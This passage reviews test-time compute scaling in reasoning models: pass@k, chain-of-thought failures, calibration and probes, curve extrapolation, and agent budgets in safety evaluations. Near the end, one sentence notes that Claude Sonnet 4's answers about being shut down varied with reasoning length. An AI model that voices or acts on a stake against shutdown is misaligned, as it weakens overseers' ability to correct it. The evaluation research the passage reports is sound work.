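Between low and medium effort, the model found solutions to 36 more problems and the system submitted 33 more correct answers. Between medium and high, the model found solutions to only three more problems, but the system submitted 11 more correct answers, so the extra effort seems mainly to have made correct answers more frequent or easier to recognize. High effort might have helped more with a higher token limit, since 16% of its answers reached the cap of 81,920 tokens.

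The same comparison on an unfamiliar problem family would help locate a failure. If neither pass@k nor the accuracy of submitted answers rises with the thinking budget, the model probably lacks a fact or a method. If only pass@k rises, the model is generating correct answers but failing to choose them. Choosing works best when a model is much better at checking answers than producing them (a wide verification-generation gap). The gap may be narrow for a model's own mistakes. Qwen3.6 scored a correct answer above a wrong one 88% of the time when gpt-oss had written the answers, but only 74% of the time when it had written them itself.

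Lucky guesses inflate pass@k on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA. But on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test across many academic fields, gpt-oss-20b at high effort got 650 of 3,600 questions wrong in all 80 attempts. Guessing at random among ten options 80 times would almost certainly hit the right one, so the model must have kept returning to the same wrong options. Even 80 failures don't prove that a model can never solve a problem, because its success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

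### Reading the chain of thought

Some failures are visible in the text a model writes. Software can easily detect the enumeration loops that Pang and Wang observed, because the model repeats the same passages until it reaches the token limit. When a model stops too early, its token count falls as problems get harder, even though it is well below the limit, as Shojaee and colleagues saw on large puzzles.

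Changes of strategy are harder to measure. Researchers often count words such as "wait" or "perhaps", but these counts can be misleading. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that the number of hedging words separated Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones fairly well on MATH-500, with an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length, which suggests the number of hedging words had mostly reflected how long the text was.

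People, or models they supervise, can instead compare a model's reasoning with a known solution. ARC Prize did this with 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three types of failure.

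In the most common failure, the model made a correct observation but did not infer a rule of the game from it. In one game, Opus identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and then pour to copy the target pattern.

In other games, the models mistook the game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the brick-breaking game Breakout.

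The remaining type was success without understanding. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, so a tester looking only at that level would have seen no problem. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept using the same theory and never recovered.

The two models also failed differently. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then drifted to others. More thinking might help a model that hasn't settled on an idea, but only lead one that has settled on a wrong idea to elaborate its error. ARC Prize did not vary the effort in this analysis, so it did not test this. The standard test did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so its traces came from a separate mode designed to draw out fuller explanations and may not match what it did in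 the scored runs.

A deeper difficulty is that the written reasoning need not have produced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a chain of thought off after each of its $T$ tokens and measured the probability $p_k$ that the model would give its eventual answer after only $k$ of them. Their score for causal importance is

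$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model had in effect decided before it wrote anything.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym. The score fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18, but it rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to recover the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. These were small models without prior training on long reasoning, so the proportions may not hold for current ones. The test is still useful because it is effectively a budget sweep within a single chain. If the answer doesn't change as the chain grows, extra tokens of the same kind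 are unlikely to help.

### Warning signs without an answer key

Users usually have no answer key in everyday use, so they might rely on the model's stated confidence, agreement between several answers, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right.

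*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were well calibrated on two older exam benchmarks but poorly calibrated on GPQA, SimpleQA and StrategyQA (multi-step common-sense questions), where they typically reported more than 85% confidence and were often wrong. Training can reduce this overconfidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and calibration also improved on GPQA and trivia questions, though clear errors remained. *RL-ARC* (2026) reported that earlier calibration methods tended to leave confidence mostly high on unseen tasks, while its own method spread it more widely.

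Agreement between answers is often a better sign, but reasoning makes it less trustworthy. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, using the same weights. With thinking on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On GPQA, the probability of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the 8B model. A model that reaches the same wrong answer every time looks certain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that neither agreement nor low uncertainty about individual tokens could be used to tell when voting was safe for small models on hard science questions. For AI agents, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found consistently wrong results on 5.5% to 10% of tasks, which no threshold on agreement can filter out.

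Agreement still carried over to new benchmarks better than some other signals. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, its AUROC fell from 0.92 on MATH-500 to 0.81 on four other benchmarks. In most of the models, the AUROC of answer length fell more than that of any other signal. When Qwen3-8B assigned a higher probability to its own answer, the answer was more likely to be correct with thinking off but more likely to be wrong with thinking on. A combination of six signals, fitted on MATH-500, did no better than agreement alone on the other benchmarks.

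Probes can be very accurate on the kind of problem they were trained on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the intermediate answers in long chains of thought. By stopping a model once a probe was confident enough, they saved up to 24% of its tokens without losing accuracy, which makes the probe a working detector of unnecessary thinking. They then moved the probes between datasets, including KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. These are the results for an 8B model distilled from R1:

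| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | MATH | 0.84 | 3 points |
| MATH | AIME | 0.76 | 28 points |
| MATH | KnowLogic | 0.63 | 8 points |
| KnowLogic | KnowLogic | 0.67 | 7 points |
| KnowLogic | MATH | 0.74 | 19 points |
| KnowLogic | AIME | 0.81 | 31 points |

A probe may therefore still rank answers well on a new dataset even when its scores no longer correspond to the same probability of being correct. A rule such as "stop at 90% confidence" would then fail without any visible sign. Probes that read only the question have a similar limit. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and Pacchiardi, 2025) found that probes trained on trivia worked on other factual questions but faltered on maths.

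Changing the thinking budget can also make a probe predict less well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict gpt-oss-20b's success on maths before the model began to answer. As effort rose from low to high, the model's accuracy increased from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss.

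In nearly all these experiments, the new data were unfamiliar to the probe or the calibration method, but not necessarily to the language model. Maths, science and trivia benchmarks are ordinary material for current models, so there is still little evidence on how the signals behave when a task family is new to the model.

Even a reliable signal that an answer is wrong does not show whether more thinking would correct it, as Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge*. They used a probe to choose the 10% of school maths questions on which a model would sample more answers and vote. Choosing with the probe beat choosing at random in both of their experiments, but beat using the model's own judgement of its answers in only one. If a model has no method for solving a problem, a perfect probe would still flag the error and send the question for more thinking, which would be wasted.

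## Extrapolating test-time scaling curves

People use a test-time scaling curve to predict how a model would do on the same tasks with a larger budget, or they assume that a gain measured on one kind of task will appear on another. A prediction for a larger budget fails if the curve bends beyond the last measured point. Each set of problems has its own curve, so a prediction for another kind of task can fail at any budget.

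### Thinking for longer than in training

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tested several open reasoning models on the 2025 AIME with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times the longest chains allowed in training. Accuracy rose with the token budget at first but hardly changed between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a method meant to prevent this. Training allowed at most 16,000 tokens, but the model kept improving up to 32,000. It scored 43.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 35.5% for the original model. Its pass@32 rose only from 65.2% to 67.2%, less than one extra problem on a 30-question test, which is little evidence that it could solve problems the original never solved.

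One of the method's three ingredients is a starting model with a wide verification-generation gap, meaning that it checks answers much better than it finds them. Setlur and colleagues compared two tasks using Llama 3.2-3B. In Countdown, finding an expression that reaches the target requires a search, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. After training with limits of about 500 to 1,000 tokens, the model continued to solve more Countdown problems when given 8 to 16 times its training budget. In multiplication of long numbers, where the model was poor at checking its work, 16 times the budget added at most 2 points.

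They then fine-tuned the model on multiplication solutions that included checks of intermediate steps, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The gains now continued beyond the training budget, which supports their explanation. However, the solutions came from a larger reasoning model, and the fine-tuned model may have learned from them to multiply better as well as to check better.

Another ingredient is the penalty that reinforcement learning applies to failed attempts, which also makes the end-of-text token less probable. Some of that probability shifts to continuing, for instance with another check. SFT has no such penalty and teaches the model to stop where the example solutions stop. When Setlur and colleagues removed the penalty in Countdown, the number of checks and the length of the chains stopped growing. On hard maths problems, doubling the test budget widened the lead of the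 model trained with the penalty.

The remaining ingredient is a curriculum that raises the difficulty and the token limit together. Training on easy maths problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens gave the best accuracy at 4,000, but no gain from 8,000 to 32,000, because training had punished attempts that needed more room. A limit of 16,000 from the start made learning harder, and the resulting model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained at 8,000. Hard problems with a limit of 8,000 also taught the model to stop too soon. The final model therefore practised on easy problems at 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones at 16,000. As a rule of thumb, Setlur and colleagues choose the smallest reasonable limit $B$ for which

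$$J(2B)\le 1.2\,J(B)$$

where $J$ is the model's performance on the next set of training problems. At that limit, doubling the budget would improve the score by at most a fifth.

These comparisons show that the best model at a small budget can be a poor choice at a large one. However, they mostly test extrapolation to longer reasoning. Each model was tested on the kind of task it was trained on, either maths or Countdown, so the experiments do not show whether a habit of checking helps a model keep improving with more compute on a task family left out of training.

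### Peaks on competition maths

Some curves turn down after rising at first, as those of the regression models could. *When More Thinking Hurts* tested 32B versions of R1 and s1 on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, using budget forcing to set the length of the chain:

| Budget in tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
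| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Between 500 and 8,000 tokens, R1 gained an average of 6.4 points per doubling of tokens. At that rate it would have reached about 60% at 16,000 tokens, five points more than it did.

The evidence for a slowdown is stronger than the evidence for a decline. R1's fall of 0.9 points equals about half a problem on the 60-problem test. The paper's count of changed answers also conflicts with its accuracy figures. Beyond 12,000 tokens, it lists 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong, which would be a net loss of 55 correct answers out of 60.

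The best budget also depended on the problems. On GPQA, R1 did best at about 10,000 tokens. On MATH-500, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest difficulty level to 7,500 for the hardest. A single curve for a test of mixed difficulty averages over these differences, so its peak would move if the test had more hard problems.

Accuracy can also peak because of how the software prolongs the chain of thought. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, made two small R1-distilled models continue thinking many times on five reasoning tasks. With ordinary budget forcing, accuracy rose and then fell as the models became repetitive. The researchers then let the models refer back only to the question, their first block of reasoning and the shortest later block. Accuracy rose above the earlier peak and stayed stable over a wide range of lengths. The decline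 under budget forcing therefore did not mark the limit of what these models could do with more computation.

### Repeated guessing

Setlur and colleagues use a simple model of repeated guessing to explain why checking matters so much. A solver makes up to $k$ guesses and stops as soon as a perfect checker accepts one. If each guess is correct with probability $q$ and the guesses are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

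$$(1-q)^k$$

If each guess has a 20% chance of being correct, the failure rate is 41% after four guesses and 3% after 16. If the chance is 2%, the failure rate is still 72% after 16 guesses and 27% after 64. A harder family of problems can therefore need many times as many guesses to reach the same failure rate, even when the checker never makes a mistake.

A real model does make mistakes when it checks. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of its correct guesses and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. With enough guesses, its accuracy approaches

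$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

If the checker never accepts a wrong guess, $b$ is 0 and the limit is 100%. If it accepts right and wrong guesses at the same rate, $a$ equals $b$ and the limit is $q$, so more guesses don't change accuracy. Between these extremes, the same checker gives a lower limit on a harder family, because more of the guesses are wrong. For a checker that accepts 90% of correct guesses and 10% of wrong ones, the limit is 69% when $q$ is 20%, but only 16% when $q$ is 2%.

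The table shows accuracy for five invented task families. In the third row, the solver uses this 90%/10% checker and submits its last guess if the checker accepts none.

| Chance per guess and checker | 1 guess | 4 guesses | 16 guesses | 64 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, perfect checker | 20% | 59% | 97% | 100% |
| 2%, perfect checker | 2% | 8% | 28% | 73% |
| 20%, imperfect checker | 20% | 49% | 69% | 69% |
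| 20%, no ability to check | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% on most problems, 0% on the other 30%, perfect checker | 14% | 41% | 68% | 70% |

After 16 guesses, accuracy is between 20% and 69% on every family except the one in the top row. Someone who had measured only that family would expect near-perfect accuracy on the others.

A few measurements on the new family help, but extrapolating from them can still overestimate or underestimate accuracy. When the solver can't solve 30% of the problems, accuracy rises by 27 points with each of the first two fourfold increases in guesses. A straight line would predict 95% after a third increase, but accuracy levels off at 70%. With a 2% chance of success per guess, the first fourfold increase adds only 6 points, and a straight line would predict 19% after 64 guesses, when the true figure is 73%.

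Real tests mix problems of many difficulties. Each increase in the compute budget then lets the model solve another group of problems, and accuracy can rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the budget over a wide range. The slope depends on how many problems the test contains at each level of difficulty, so there is no reason to expect the same slope on another test.

The formula also assumes independent guesses, but a model that keeps reasoning in one text can see what it tried before. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that repeatedly revise or combine a model's earlier answers, using three models on two sets of competition maths problems and one set of reasoning games. On average, 53.8% of runs had become stuck by the fourth iteration in an "attractor", the paper's term for a group of similar answers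 that the method rarely leaves.

Getting stuck on a correct answer is harmless, but Rance and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of the attractors contained only wrong answers even though another run of the same model on the same problem had ended in a group with a correct one. Alternating between two models reduced the share of runs that got stuck by 21.2 percentage points and led to correct answers that independent sampling had not found. Sixteen attempts in sequence may therefore include only a few distinct ideas, in which case the curve will flatten sooner than the formula implies. The experiments repeated whole answers, so the effect within a single chain of thought could be larger or smaller.

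### Fitted curves

The simplest formula for a test-time scaling curve is a straight line in the logarithm of the budget. It often fits well over the measured range but has to fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A power law in which the error falls toward a fixed floor avoids that problem, but it can't represent a curve that changes direction.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a family of formulas that can bend. With a single input and one bend, a simple version is

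$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x^{c_1}}{d}\right)^{1/|f|}\right)^{-f}$$

Here $y$ is the error, $x$ might be the length of the chain of thought, and $a$ is the error that remains however large $x$ becomes. On a plot with logarithmic axes, $y-a$ first follows a straight line with slope $-c_0$, then bends where $x^{c_1}=d$ and follows a line with a different slope. The value of $f$ determines how sharp the bend is and whether the error then falls faster or more slowly. The full formula allows several bends and several inputs, such as model size and the amount of training data, and has extra terms for cases where increasing an input eventually raises the error.

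Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and several alternatives to part of each dataset, then compared the predictions with points they had held back. Their formula was the most accurate on 89% of the language tasks and 61% of the image tasks. Almost all of the predictions were about training, such as the effect of more data. The one test-time prediction was of the error on AIME problems at different chain-of-thought lengths. In each case, the fitted and held-back points came from the same task.

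They also used a simulation to find out when such forecasts fail. Even with noise-free data, the formula predicted the curve beyond a bend only when some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend. Repeating a small-budget sweep many times would therefore not reveal a bend far beyond the sweep's largest budget.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, fitted accuracy to the size of the problem instead. They gave R1-distilled models of five sizes four simple tasks: adding $n$ numbers, checking whether $n$ brackets match, deciding whether a string of $n$ digits has an even number of ones, and finding an item in a list of $n$. Accuracy followed

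$$p(n)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

where $p_0$ is the accuracy on the smallest problems, $p_\infty$ is the level to which it falls on very large ones, and $\nu$ sets how quickly it falls. For addition, $\nu$ was about 26 for the 1.5B model and 364 for the 70B model. If accuracy started at 100% and fell towards zero, the small model would solve 2% of sums with 100 numbers and the large one 76%.

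The length of correct answers grew as a power of $n$. The two fits estimate how often a model will solve a larger problem of the same kind and how many tokens it will need. But Laber and colleagues fitted each task separately, so the value of $\nu$ for addition does not predict accuracy on brackets. The models' thinking length was also not fixed in advance, so the fits do not show how much a larger thinking budget would help.

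None of these formulas includes a measure of how much a task differs from the training data. A forecast for an unfamiliar task would need one.

### Larger budgets for agents

In 2026, several organizations that evaluate AI agents raised the agents' token budgets well above usual levels. An agent works in steps and often uses tools, such as a command line. Its budget covers everything it reads and writes during the task, so a larger budget allows more actions and attempts as well as more thinking.

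In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the company Irregular on hacking tasks. It found that success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, up to 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10. AISI warned that the result might not apply outside cybersecurity.

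McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI then tested other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same harness on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Raised budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
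| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath score rose by 3.5 points per doubling of the budget. HealthBench's budget doubled more than nine times, so at the same rate its score would have risen by 33 points instead of 0.3. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems, but no plausible error would explain so large a difference. A lack of tools doesn't explain it either, since the models gained 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

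McFadyen and colleagues kept the thinking limit at 16,000 tokens per call, so these gains came from more calls. The models could submit up to 999 answers to a problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when it didn't. The repeated-guessing model predicts such a difference.

Even the smaller figure reflects lenient scoring, which counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep correct answers.

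The flat curve on HealthBench also depends on how the models used their tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total token budget among ten separate runs and counted only the best one, the share of conversations with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. The models could therefore produce better answers than they gave in a single long run, though a user would need a way to pick out the best one.

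Agents that write software gave mixed results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks can get, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to a set level such as 50%. It calls this length the model's time horizon. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate of its time horizon.

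This fits the small gains on the two software benchmarks, where the usual budgets were already large. Extra tokens improve results on the same benchmarks much more at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of its research, reports an improvement of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

Longer software projects can use far more test-time compute. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to do this without AI. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many other software benchmarks limit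 spending to about $1 to $10 per task, which would have ended the toolkit run early.

These programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the originals in pretraining. The models succeeded on some programs for which Epoch AI found no sign of memorization, but the benchmark is still better evidence about long tasks than about unfamiliar ones.

### Forecasts and safety evaluations

A low token budget can make a model look much less capable than it is. On its hacking tasks, AISI estimates that the strongest models' time horizon at an 80% success rate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. AISI wrote in May 2026 that the longest task in this set takes a person 12 hours, and that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a time horizon.

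The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one. Newer models make better use of large budgets, so a fixed low limit hides more of their ability than that of older models.

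The token budget can change the conclusion of a safety evaluation. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures, but an attacker can choose a larger budget. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound when the curve is still rising.

A flat curve near zero is much weaker evidence of a limit than a flat curve following a long rise. McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve level if, at the largest budget, it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase. Under repeated guessing with a perfect checker, a problem family with a success rate of one in a thousand per guess meets that condition after four guesses, when accuracy is only 0.4%, even though a thousand guesses would solve 63% of the family.

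Some agents also stop well before they reach the limit. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr describes a test that allows agents ten hours to train a language model. Several stopped after two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. The harness can also hide or create a gain. GPT-6 Astra's score rose steeply with effort in one harness and hardly at all in another.

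The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, argues in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that returns to test-time compute diminish and that performance eventually levels off. The paper's graph compares different models that used different numbers of tokens, so it can't isolate the effect of giving one model more tokens. Diminishing returns are consistent with AISI's results. If every doubling of tokens adds the same number of points, the average gain per added token halves each time.

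Cost then sets the practical limit. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success falls at first as longer runs begin to succeed, then rises when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. An evaluator can use the minimum to judge what an attacker could afford, but it is not the limit of the model's capability.

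Using a curve measured on maths to predict results elsewhere can cause errors in the other direction. A developer who expects longer thinking to make a medical assistant more reliable needs to test it on medical cases at several thinking budgets and score its final answers. Tests of a model's behavior also need to cover a range of budgets, since Claude Sonnet 4's answers about being shut down changed with the length of its reasoning.

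AISI has found one pattern that does extend across tasks. In 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed rose with the time a person would need. This could help evaluators choose a token budget for a new task in those fields, but it is only a rough guide because AISI's figures don't agree. Its fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 implies that an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while its own examples, thousands of tokens for a minute of work and millions for an hour, differ by a factor of about a thousand. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved, so they can't show whether agents will be able to solve a new task, only roughly how many tokens they would need if they can.

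AISI plans to look for a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It will have to measure that point again for new models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models McFadyen and colleagues tested leveled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at much larger budgets.
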